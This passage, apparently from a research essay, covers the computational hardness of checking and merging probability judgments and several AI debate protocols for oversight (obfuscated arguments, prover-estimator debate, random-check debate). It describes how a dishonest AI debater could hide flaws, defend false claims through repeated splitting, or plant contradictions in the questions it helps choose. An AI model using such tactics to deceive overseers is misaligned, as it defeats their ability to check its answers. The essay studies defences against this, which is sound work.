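A proof of coherence can be much shorter than a full joint distribution over a million atoms, which would be slow to go through. If k stated probabilities are coherent, then a joint distribution that uses at most k + 1 atoms yields them all. Suppose an overseer has asked about each of twenty modules and each of the 190 pairs of modules. Proving that these 210 answers are coherent requires listing at most 211 atoms with their probabilities, which a computer can add up, but finding suitable atoms among more than a million is hard.

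The problem is as hard as any in NP because it includes ordinary satisfiability. If every stated probability is 1, the answers are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together, and deciding that is the classic NP-complete problem. Ordinary satisfiability is easy for some kinds of statement. For example, a computer can quickly decide whether a list of statements that each join two claims, such as "A or B" and "not A or C", can all be true. This ease disappears with probabilities between 0 and 1. *From Bell Inequalities to Tsirelson's Theorem* (Avis, Moriyama and Owari, 2008) reports that the problem is NP-complete even when the answers cover only single claims and disagreements between pairs, as in the auditor example. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) states that it is also NP-complete when the answers give the probabilities that groups of claims are all true,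 for any fixed limit of two or more claims per group.

The difficulty lies in finding the bettor's largest possible payout, which the bettor has to know to be sure of a profit from selling tickets on disagreements. With three auditors and one ticket on each pair, it is plainly 2. With a hundred auditors and a different stake on each of the 4,950 pairs, the bettor has to find the split into approvers and rejecters that maximizes the total stake on pairs that disagree. This is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

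Coherence is also easier to prove than incoherence. *New Bell inequalities for the singlet state* reports that deciding whether a proposed inequality *fails* for some atom, or possible outcome, is NP-complete. A bet with a sure profit is an inequality that holds in every atom, so one atom in which the bet loses is enough to refute it, but in general there is probably no short proof that no such atom exists. One can infer a similar asymmetry in debate. A critic could allege a contradiction by proposing a bet, and the defender could answer by naming an outcome in which the bet loses, which the judge could check at once. If the defender names nothing, the judge can't tell whether no such outcome exists or the defender failed to find it.

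Programs can still solve many cases. Finger describes column generation, which avoids writing out all the atoms. It starts with k + 1 combinations of answers, weighted so that they yield the stated probabilities. Some may be impossible, such as one in which both modules are sound but "both are sound" is false. In each round, the program uses a solver for ordinary satisfiability to look for a possible combination that would let it move weight away from the impossible ones. The answers are coherent if the program can remove all the weight from the impossible combinations, and incoherent if it runs out of useful combinations first. The method always reaches the right answer, but the number of rounds may double with each additional stated probability.

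Even an overseer who knows that the answers are coherent may struggle to use them. Suppose each of three modules is faulty with probability 0.1. The probability that at least one is faulty lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and Boole's simple bounds give the corresponding range for any number of modules. If the overseer learns that each pair of modules is faulty together with probability 0.05, the range narrows to between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how often all three fail together. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) proves that finding either end of such a range is NP-hard in general, even when the overseer has only single and pairwise probabilities and knows that they are coherent. The problem becomes easy if the overseer has the probability of every combination of faults, but twenty modules have over a million combinations.

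### Prices from a full joint distribution

An overseer could instead keep a joint distribution from the start and update it as judgments arrive. Its probabilities would always be coherent. Prediction markets have a well-studied way of doing this, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which Robin Hanson designed. It is an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price for every bet and trades with anyone who accepts. Let q_ω be the number of tickets sold so far that pay out in atom ω. The market maker keeps track of a cost,

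C(q) = b ln Σ_ω e^(q_ω/b),

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises it. The price of a very small bet on atom ω is

p_ω = e^(q_ω/b) / Σ_τ e^(q_τ/b),

where the sum in the denominator covers all the atoms. The number b controls how far a purchase moves the prices. A larger b means smaller moves. The price of a claim is the sum of the prices of the atoms in which it is true, so the prices always come from a single joint distribution.

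If the market starts with no tickets sold, the market maker can lose at most b times the natural logarithm of the number of atoms. For n yes-or-no claims that is nb ln 2, which grows only in proportion to n, so the arrangement is affordable. The obstacle is computation, because the sums have 2^n terms. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that computing LMSR prices is #P-hard even if traders can bet only on statements that join two claims with "or", so a general shortcut for calculating these sums is very unlikely.

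A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting solutions can be much harder than finding one. For example, given a list of statements that each join two claims with "or", a computer can quickly find a way to make them all true, if there is one, but counting all the ways is #P-hard. Chen and colleagues showed that a fast method for computing LMSR prices could also be used to do this counting quickly.

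An atom ω has weight e^(q_ω/b), and the price of a claim is the total weight of the atoms in which it is true divided by the total weight of all atoms. Before any trades, every atom has weight 1. A trader buys b ln 4 tickets on "A or B", then b ln 4 tickets on "not A or B". Each purchase quadruples the weight of every atom in which the statement is true.

| Atom | At the start | After buying "A or B" | After also buying "not A or B" |
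|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Only A true | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Only B true | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Neither true | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total weight | 4 | 13 | 40 |

Each solution, an atom that makes both statements true, has weight 16. The other atoms have a total weight of 8, which is less than the weight of one solution. Dividing the total weight of all the atoms, 40, by 16 gives 2.5, which rounds down to the number of solutions, 2. These are the two atoms in which B is true.

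The market maker quotes only prices, but the trader can work out the total weight from them. The first total is always known, and here it is 13. The second purchase multiplies the weight behind "not A or B" by 4 and raises its price from 9/13 to 0.9, so the new total must be 4 × 13 × (9/13) / 0.9 = 40.

The same steps work for n claims and k statements if the trader buys b ln 2^n tickets on each statement. A solution then has weight 2^(kn), because each of the k purchases multiplies its weight by 2^n. Any other atom misses at least one of these multiplications, so its weight is at most 2^((k−1)n). If a solution exists, there are fewer than 2^n other atoms, so together they weigh less than one solution and rounding down removes them.

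The rounding can give the wrong count when there is no solution. For example, each of the four atoms violates exactly one of the statements "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B", so each atom weighs 64. Dividing their total weight of 256 by 256 gives 1, although the number of solutions is 0. The theorem still holds, because a quick test can first establish whether a solution exists.

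### Other bets and another market maker

Bets on two claims joined by "and" are just as hard to price, since buying "A and B" amounts to selling "not A or not B". Chen and colleagues also considered bets on rankings, such as the finishing order of a horse race. Pricing is #P-hard if traders bet on which horse finishes in which position, and also if they bet on which of two horses finishes ahead of the other. An auctioneer who only matches willing buyers with willing sellers can process bets on finishing positions quickly, so the difficulty there comes from having to quote a price for every bet. Some markets are easier, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found a quick exact method for bets on how far each team advances in a knockout tournament.

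The problem isn't peculiar to the logarithmic formula. Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers*, studied a market maker whose greatest possible loss is a fixed amount C₀, however many atoms there are. With N atoms, its cost C is the solution of

(1/N) Σ_j ln(C − q_j) = ln C₀,

and the price of atom j is proportional to 1/(C − q_j). They proved that this market maker is also #P-hard to price, again by counting solutions. In the two-statement example, let C₀ be 1 and let a trader buy 3 tickets on each statement. The two solutions now pay out 6 and the other two atoms pay out 3, so C is about 6.30 and each solution has a price of about 0.458. Dividing 1 by that price gives 2.18, which rounds down to 2. Papireddygari and colleagues extended the result to a wider family of market makers.

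They also gave an algorithm that estimates C to within any chosen percentage, with a probability of success as close to 1 as desired. It narrows down C by repeated halving. At each step it calculates exactly how much the atoms with the largest payout contribute to the equation, and estimates the contribution of the rest from a random sample. However, the algorithm requires the largest payout and the number of atoms that share it as input. In the hard cases built from two-claim statements, the atoms with the largest payout are the solutions whenever any exist, so the input includes the number of solutions, and counting them is what makes pricing hard.

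The algorithm is more useful when that input is easy to compute. Papireddygari and colleagues show how to compute it quickly when every bet is on whether a single number, such as a share price, will fall in a given range. Even then, a good estimate of C may give a poor estimate of the charge, because the charge is the difference between two costs. In the example above, a 1% error in C is 0.063, which is more than the roughly 0.050 charged for a tenth of a ticket on one of the solutions. For cases where the input can't feasibly be computed, Papireddygari and colleagues offer another method, but its answer can be wrong by a factor of 64, and they warn that such an error could be catastrophic for a market maker.

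### Which results carry over to oversight

These theorems concern logic and markets, and none of the papers that prove them discusses AI oversight, so the matches in this table are inferences.

| Task in oversight | Matching problem | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether separate answers contradict each other | Probabilistic satisfiability | NP-complete |
| Find the range for "at least one part is faulty" from single and pairwise answers | Best bounds on a union of events | NP-hard |
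| Combine many uncertain reports into exact probabilities | LMSR pricing | #P-hard |

Repairing the answers by projection is at least as hard as checking them. A projection leaves a set of answers unchanged only if they are already coherent, so anyone who could always project quickly could also check quickly.

An overseer who updates by Bayes's rule does the same sums as an LMSR market maker, even without running a market. Suppose the four atoms for A and B start out equally probable. A first report is four times as likely to arrive if "A or B" is true as if it is false, and a second, independent report does the same for "not A or B". Updating on both reports multiplies the atoms' weights by 4 in the same pattern as the two purchases, and gives B a probability of 32/40, or 0.8. With many reports about many pairs of claims, exact updating is as hard as exact pricing, so Chen and colleagues'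 theorem covers an ideal Bayesian overseer as well as a market maker.

However, all these results are about the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every set of questions (assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe), but they don't show that a typical set is hard. The hard cases in the pricing proof are also rather extreme. With twenty claims, each report would have to be more than a million times as likely if its statement were true as if it were false. Few judgments of software are that conclusive, and the proof doesn't show how hard it is to combine weaker ones.

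A computer can list every atom for a set of twenty claims, but not for a set of fifty, which has more than a thousand trillion.

Larger sets are manageable if the questions have the right structure. Suppose an overseer splits a question into three subquestions and keeps splitting each of those into three more, until there are 40 claims on four levels. If every answer concerns only a claim and the three directly below it, the claims form 13 overlapping groups of four. Each group has 16 atoms, so a linear program needs only 208 unknown probabilities instead of 2^40 (over a trillion). The program requires each group to have a proper joint distribution and overlapping groups to assign the same probability to any claim they share. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) proves that a program of this kind decides coherence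 exactly, and quickly as long as the groups stay small.

This method also works for the ring of 101 auditors, whose contradiction smaller separate checks missed. The overseer can cover the ring with 99 overlapping groups of three that all include the first auditor. The estimates for neighbouring groups must then match on how often the first auditor votes with the third, the fourth and so on, even though nobody was asked about these frequencies. Following the shared frequencies from group to group around the ring exposes the contradiction.

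However, this structure is easy to lose. If all the modules use one shared library, the overseer can add a claim about that library to every group, which only doubles the number of unknowns. Twenty such libraries would multiply it by about a million. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) cites a result that, when links are placed at random and their number exceeds a certain multiple of the number of claims, the largest group almost certainly has to grow in proportion to the whole set. Real decompositions aren't random, so this result is more a warning about cross-links than a prediction of how large the groups will be.

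A linear program can't express the constraint that one probability must be the product of two others, which an overseer might impose, for instance, because two modules are supposed to be independent. Ganian and colleagues proved that with constraints of this type, deciding coherence is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, even if each stated probability concerns only one yes-or-no claim.

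*Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (Hossain and Wang, 2024) also showed that structure can make pricing easier. Computing LMSR prices can take less time than listing every outcome if the permitted bets have a bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of outcomes from which the bets can pick out every subset. Bets on ranges of a single number have a VC dimension of 2, because no range can include the outer two of three values without the middle one. But pricing may still be too slow when there are many outcomes, since even the square root of 2^60 is over a billion.

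Approximating prices does not always avoid the intractability either, even though an overseer rarely needs more than two decimal places. Suppose a list of "or" statements may or may not have a solution. We add a new claim E, change each statement to "the statement is true, or E is", and add the rule that if E is true, every other claim is true too. The new list has exactly one solution in which E is true, plus one in which E is false for each solution of the original list. If traders have bought so many tickets on these statements that only solutions have noticeable weight, the price of E is close to 1 when the original list has no solution and at most about 0.5 when it has one. Anyone who could always estimate this price to within 0.2 could therefore tell whether the original list has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem when statements can join three claims. The new statements join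 up to four claims, so the argument doesn't cover bets on pairs.

An overseer may also not need a joint distribution, for example when the only question is whether every part is sound, which can be answered by multiplying conditional answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) goes further with a protocol that avoids merging probabilities. A person questions a single AI model and accepts its answer only on the basis of checks it passes, each of which has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one in ten and the checks are independent, the chance that a false claim passes three of them is at most one in a thousand.

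That approach depends on having checks with a known error rate. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some subtasks still require judgment on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another is scheming. Nobody can firmly bound the chance of error on these subtasks, so the overseer must again merge uncertain answers.

Incomplete checks can still be useful. *Latent Coherence* compared language models' direct probability judgments with the values implied by their answers about separate cases. For every model tested, answers with large discrepancies had two to five times the error of coherent ones. A check like this would miss the ring of auditors, but it needs only a few extra questions.

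The worst case matters more if the system under review helps choose the questions, because it could build a large set of claims around a contradiction it already knows about, without having to search for one. This is an inference that no experiment in these papers tests. An opponent who has not planted a contradiction must find one before exploiting it, and that search can be as hard for the opponent as for the overseer. Against such an opponent, the overseer may need protection only from contradictions that can be found with limited computing power.

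## Guarantees against opponents with limited computing power

De Finetti's Dutch book argument applies no matter how hard a contradiction is to find. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the laws of arithmetic, so a coherent judge has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Coherence requires a probability of 1 for every mathematical truth, including those that nobody has worked out, and no human or computer meets that standard. A weaker standard allows incoherence as long as no opponent with limited computing power can profit from it.

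### Prices that no fast trader can beat forever

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard of this kind for a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. As before, the probabilities serve as prices, and anyone can buy or sell tickets at that day's price. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. It is fast if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

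Each day, the trader's cash and tickets have a possible value under every assignment of true and false that the list of proved statements still allows. A trader *exploits* the prices if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Such a trader risks a bounded amount and can win without bound. A *logical inductor* is a program whose prices no fast trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a program exists for any theorem prover.

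This condition implies that every price converges. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches the proof. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy one ticket at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, gaining 0.2 each time without risking more than 0.4. The prices are also coherent once they have converged. If they contained the release reviewers' contradiction, a trader could place the same three-ticket bet every day and gain at least 0.1 each time.

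Logical inductors also assign sensible probabilities to statements they cannot yet settle. If no fast method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10% as n grows. The true value is always 0 or 1, so a price of 10% is wrong for every digit, but no fast trader can make unlimited money from the error.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote about mathematical reasoning, and their guarantee is little help to an overseer with one release to judge. A trader exploits the prices only if its winnings grow without limit. A trader who gains 0.1 from each of the first thousand reviews and nothing afterwards wins only 100, so the prices can still belong to a logical inductor. Anyone could replace the prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones, and the result would still satisfy the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their algorithm uses its resources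 inefficiently and has poor convergence bounds, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### A flaw that neither side can find

Limits on computing power can also help a dishonest debater avoid being caught. In the halving example that Irving and colleagues used to explain debate, the opponent always knew which half of the range had the wrong count of primes. The obfuscated arguments problem arises when the opponent knows an argument is wrong but can't find the error.

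Barnes and Christiano illustrate the obfuscated arguments problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test that shows a number is not prime without finding its factors, and adds a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X. At least one of these two claims is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one is false could also find a factor by repeatedly halving the search range, and nobody knows a fast way to find one on an ordinary computer.

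*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the range into many intervals and claims that none contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, so the opponent may have to check nearly all of them to find a false one. Debating one branch at a time was attractive because it avoided this work.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say that the proof of the primality test must have a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains a flaw but can't point to one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the other. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof.

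Barnes and Christiano were more worried by their debates between people, which were about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every physics question they studied. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. In one pair of arguments, each had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about such a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

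They also give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated claim A that has an even chance of being true and that neither side can settle, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and each has a 50% chance of being that one.

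The debater then splits both assertions in the same way. For "A", the debater picks another even-chance claim B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". The debater uses a third claim, C, to split "if A, then F". Exactly one of the four resulting assertions is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false.

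*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to catch debaters who claim to know answers they don't. The honest debater multiplies two known primes and asks a fresh copy of the opponent about the factors of the result. If the copy claims to know the answer but gets it wrong, this shows that the opponent makes false claims of knowledge. The test needs questions that the honest debater can answer and that the opponent can't distinguish from real ones. For some problems, producing a question together with its answer is as hard as solving the problem. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, instead makes the debater write out the whole argument, down to steps that a human can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that for a large code change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

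### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed who has to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer and splits it into subclaims, while another, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The prover is rewarded only if it points to a probability that is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. An obfuscated argument therefore doesn't help the prover, because the prover can't find the flaw either. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program with all its logic in one giant function. The reviewer can say that it is probably full of bugs without knowing where they are, and the person who wrote it probably doesn't know either.

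In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revised version of their 2025 paper, which corrects an error in the main theorem. The revised protocol has d rounds of splitting and a number ρ that sets how fragile an argument may be. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers the original question yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability picks yes or no. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives 1/ρ^(d+1).
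2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution for the subclaims. A random draw from it makes each subclaim true or false, and the merging rule turns these values into a 1 or a 0 for the current claim. If the prover said "too low", its reward is this number minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", its reward is the reverse, and if it said "about right", it gets nothing. In the first round, the reward is scaled down by a factor of ρ^d.
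4. The prover picks one subclaim. The probability that the joint distribution gives it becomes the new number to attack, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with rewards ρ times as large.
5. After the last split, a human judges the remaining subclaim. The prover again says whether the estimator's probability was too low or too high, and the human's answer replaces the random draw. This reward is not scaled down.

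The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Step 3 in effect checks coherence between two levels of detail. If the prover named the right direction, it gains, on average, the difference between the probability that the new joint distribution implies for the claim and the probability that the estimator stated earlier.

In the first version, the estimator could give each subclaim's probability conditional on the answers to earlier subclaims, and the judge checked whether the new probabilities were consistent with the earlier ones. By the chain rule, a full set of these conditional probabilities defines a joint distribution, so the estimator's task has changed little.

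### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true. Both systems can determine that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither can identify which one any better than chance. The estimator rightly gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9.

If the estimator treats the subclaims as independent, it calculates the probability that all ten are true as 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A prover who said that 0 was too low then receives 0.35 times that round's scale on average, even though 0 was correct.

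The correct joint distribution gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten atoms in which exactly one subclaim is false. The first subclaim therefore has a probability of 9/10. The second has 8/9 if the first is true, the third has 7/8 if the first two are true, and so on down to 1/2 for the ninth and 0 for the tenth. The product of these probabilities is 0, so the prover gains nothing from this check.

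The prover must now pick one subclaim and attack its probability of 0.9. Suppose a human judges that subclaim next. A prover who says "too low" gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so the average gain is zero. The average gain from saying "too high" is also zero.

The result changes if the prover knows where the flaw is but the estimator doesn't. The prover can then gain 0.1 for certain by picking any true subclaim and saying "too low", or 0.9 by picking the false one and saying "too high". When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the protocol needs an estimator that knows what the prover knows. The two could be copies of the same model, and the estimator could read the prover's context or reasoning. Irving expected that a prover much stronger than the estimator could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend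 against.

### Why an honest prover needs a robust argument

A protocol like this must guarantee both *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover with a correct answer can win, and *soundness*, meaning that a dishonest prover can't. Completeness is harder to guarantee here than it looks, because an estimator can cheat by assigning every claim a slightly lower probability than it should.

In a debate with one round of splitting and ρ = 4, the rewards are scaled by 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the prover correctly says that most papers in a field support a statistical assumption, and correctly lists two thirds of them as supporters. An honest estimator gives the claim a probability of 1, and the prover earns 1/16.

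Suppose the estimator says 0 instead to avoid losing the 1/16, and the prover replies that 0 is too low. If the estimator then rates every paper truthfully, the merged answer is 1 and the prover gains 1/4. To prevent this, the estimator has to make the majority fail in every draw, so at least a quarter of the listed papers must come out wrong each time. Some listed paper then has a probability of at most 3/4. The prover says that this paper's probability is too low, the human confirms that the paper is sound, and the prover again gains at least 1/4, so the estimator loses at least four times as much by lying as it avoids losing.

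If the prover's list has only 50 papers out of 99, the estimator can overturn the majority with one wrong entry per draw. It can spread the doubt evenly, giving every listed paper a probability of 0.98. The prover's best attack then gains 0.02, which is less than the 1/16 (about 0.06) an honest estimator would have lost, so the estimator does better by lying even though the prover has told the truth throughout.

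The stability condition rules out such arguments. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the merged answer has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, however the errors depend on one another. The majority of two thirds is stable with ρ = 4, but the list of 50 papers needs ρ = 50. Joining q true subclaims by AND needs ρ = q. If every step is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim that comes up, the prover can guarantee itself an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power.

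The first version's error was in this definition, which limited the errors in the *conditional* probabilities of the subclaims. The revised definition limits only the errors in their *overall* probabilities, so fewer arguments count as stable. The difference matters for large bodies of evidence. Suppose a prover lists 66 supporting papers out of 99, so that 17 wrong entries would overturn the majority. If each entry has at most a 5% chance of being wrong whatever the others turn out to be, the chance of 17 wrong entries is less than one in ten million. If each entry only has a 5% chance of being wrong overall, the errors can occur together, and the majority can fail about 19% of the time.

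Brown-Cohen and Irving also described a way to build stable arguments by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence. They acknowledged that this requires a reason to believe the evidence is independent, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what goes wrong if it isn't.

### What the estimator has to compute

Soundness doesn't require stability. For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small allowance. A prover that lies on a tenth of the questions therefore loses about a tenth of the payoff it would have earned by answering honestly.

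The proof uses *outcome indistinguishability*, a notion from earlier work on prediction. Each test in a set takes a question, the estimator's probabilities and a list of answers, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The answers may be the true ones or a random draw from the estimator's probabilities. The probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if every test gives nearly the same average in both cases. The tests here are all the small computations that the prover could use to decide where to attack. In the example with ten subclaims, a probability of 0.9 for each passes every test if the flaw is equally likely to be in any of them. If the prover tended to hide flaws in the last subclaim, a test that checked that subclaim's answer would give different averages in the two cases, and the estimator would have to lower its probability for that subclaim.

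Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to construct such probabilities. The estimator starts by giving all 2^q atoms the same probability. As long as some test distinguishes the estimator's answers from the true ones, the estimator shifts its probabilities in the direction the test indicates and projects them back to a proper distribution. The number of corrections is at most proportional to 2^q divided by the square of the allowed difference.

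Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. It only proves that a fairly small estimator exists, and training would have to find one. The estimator also depends on the prover it faces. The guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions, so a prover may still get away with a lie on a particular question.

The bound on the estimator's size grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, so each extra subclaim multiplies it by eight. Three subclaims give a factor of 512 and ten give about a billion. The same doubling of atoms makes exact pricing over many claims #P-hard, but here each distribution covers only the subclaims of a single step. The bound is manageable when a claim splits into three parts but useless for a list of 99 papers.

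The size also grows with 1/η², and η has to be small compared with the honest payoff. With ρ = 4, three rounds and η set to 1% of that payoff, 1/η² is about 650 million. These factors are part of an upper bound, so a trained estimator might work at a far smaller size.

Suppose the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then chooses its best reply, as in a Stackelberg game. If nearly every question has a stable decomposition that the prover can handle, completeness and soundness together imply that in every approximate equilibrium the prover is right with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, or more than 95% when ε = 0.01. The first version gave 1 − 4ε. Measured as fractions of the honest payoff, 1/ρ^(d+1), honesty may lose up to 2ε because a few questions lack a suitable decomposition, the estimator's allowance adds another ε, and each side may fall short of its best play by up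 to ε. A prover that was wrong more than 5ε of the time would therefore do better by being honest.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had led the human debates with Christiano, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also called the paper's title a bit misleading. The original problem was to tell dishonest obfuscated arguments from honest arguments that are also long and fragile, and prover-estimator debate rejects both. Barnes pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

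Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not dispute this limit. They write that the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when the decomposition is unstable, and that it rejects such arguments to err on the side of safety. In their account, the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment and wanted more debates with human participants and datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments, because the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The 2026 revision keeps the title but refers in its text to *mitigating* the problem.

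The disagreement is mostly about how many useful questions have stable arguments. Barnes acknowledged that the human debaters may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But a model might learn things without having a compact argument for them. Barnes mentioned Christiano's example of a system that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations.

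Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that the protocol treats the final human judgment as the truth, but people may be biased, for instance by rating every claim that sounds negative as improbable. Their answers to related subclaims would then contradict each other. The prover chooses the subclaims, so it could steer the debate towards such a contradiction. The estimator would then lose either by disagreeing with the human in the last round or by being incoherent in an earlier one. Irving called systematic bias a big issue. It could spoil even a review that checked every branch, and changing the rules of the debate may fix only some kinds of bias.

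### Checking one subclaim at random

Li and colleagues, who all also co-wrote the revised prover-estimator paper, designed a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. It needs no estimates. The prover answers every subclaim with yes or no, and a challenger chooses one of those answers to examine.

The challenger chooses by working out which mistakes could matter. It gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of at least zero, and looks for the weights that

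minimize Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every set B of subclaims whose reversal would change the merged answer.

The smallest possible total weight is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the decomposition at the prover's answers. If the main answer is false, the wrong subanswers form one of the sets B, so their weights add up to at least 1. A challenger who picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, therefore picks a wrong one with probability at least 1 divided by the total weight.

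Suppose a release is fit if the login module is sound and at least one of two backup systems works, and the prover says yes to all three subclaims. The prover could be lying about the login module alone or about both backups. The best weights are 1 for the login module and 1/2 for each backup, for a total of 2, so the challenger examines the login module half the time and each backup a quarter of the time. This catches either lie with probability 1/2.

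| Rule and the prover's answers | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Login module and one of two backups, all said to work | 2 | at least 1/2 |
| Majority, with two thirds of papers said to support it | 4 | at least 1/4 |
| Ten subclaims that must all hold | 10 | at least 1/10 |
| Majority, with 50 papers out of 99 said to support it | 50 | at least 1/50 |

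These numbers match the values of ρ in the previous protocol because the two conditions are equivalent. Stability depends on how often an estimator could overturn the merged answer while keeping its error on each subclaim below ε. Maximizing that frequency is the dual of the challenger's problem, so the two problems have the same optimal value once ε is factored out.

In each round, the prover splits the current claim into subclaims and answers them. It loses immediately if these answers don't yield the answer it is defending, or if the fractional block sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim by weight, and the next round examines that subclaim. After d rounds, a human judges the last claim. If the prover lies about the top claim, the lie passes to the next level with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so the human catches it with probability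 at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that chance is 1/64, and repeating the debate 191 times raises it to 95%. Those repetitions require 191 human judgments, far fewer than the 970,299 end points in the full tree when every claim splits into 99 subclaims.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. It applies to every question rather than only on average, and honest play is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it works whatever the other side does. A prover always wins if it has the right answer, a tree of robust decompositions and the ability to answer every subclaim. The challenger's method doesn't depend on the prover's strategy, so the challenger needs no training against a particular opponent. It must understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

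The protocol avoids incoherent probabilities by using yes-or-no answers instead. Its only consistency check is whether those answers produce the claimed result under the merging rule. The drawback, which Li and colleagues don't discuss, is that neither the prover nor the human judge can say that a module is *probably* sound.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of questions a checker must ask the human. It applies to trees of claims in which every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and the human is asked a different question at each end point. A checker that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − e, whether the main claim is true or false, must ask at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d questions. To be right 95% of the time about the list of 50 papers, a checker must examine at least 45. The same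 accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds requires at least 58 human judgments. The protocol's 191 is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible.

In the proof, a checker asks at most m questions about a tree in which every answer supports the main claim. Fractional block sensitivity guarantees a set of end points whose answers would overturn the main claim if they changed, and for which the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. If only those answers change, a checker who asks about none of them sees the same answers as before and gives the same verdict, which is now wrong. The bound holds even for a checker who can see the whole tree and talk freely with the prover.

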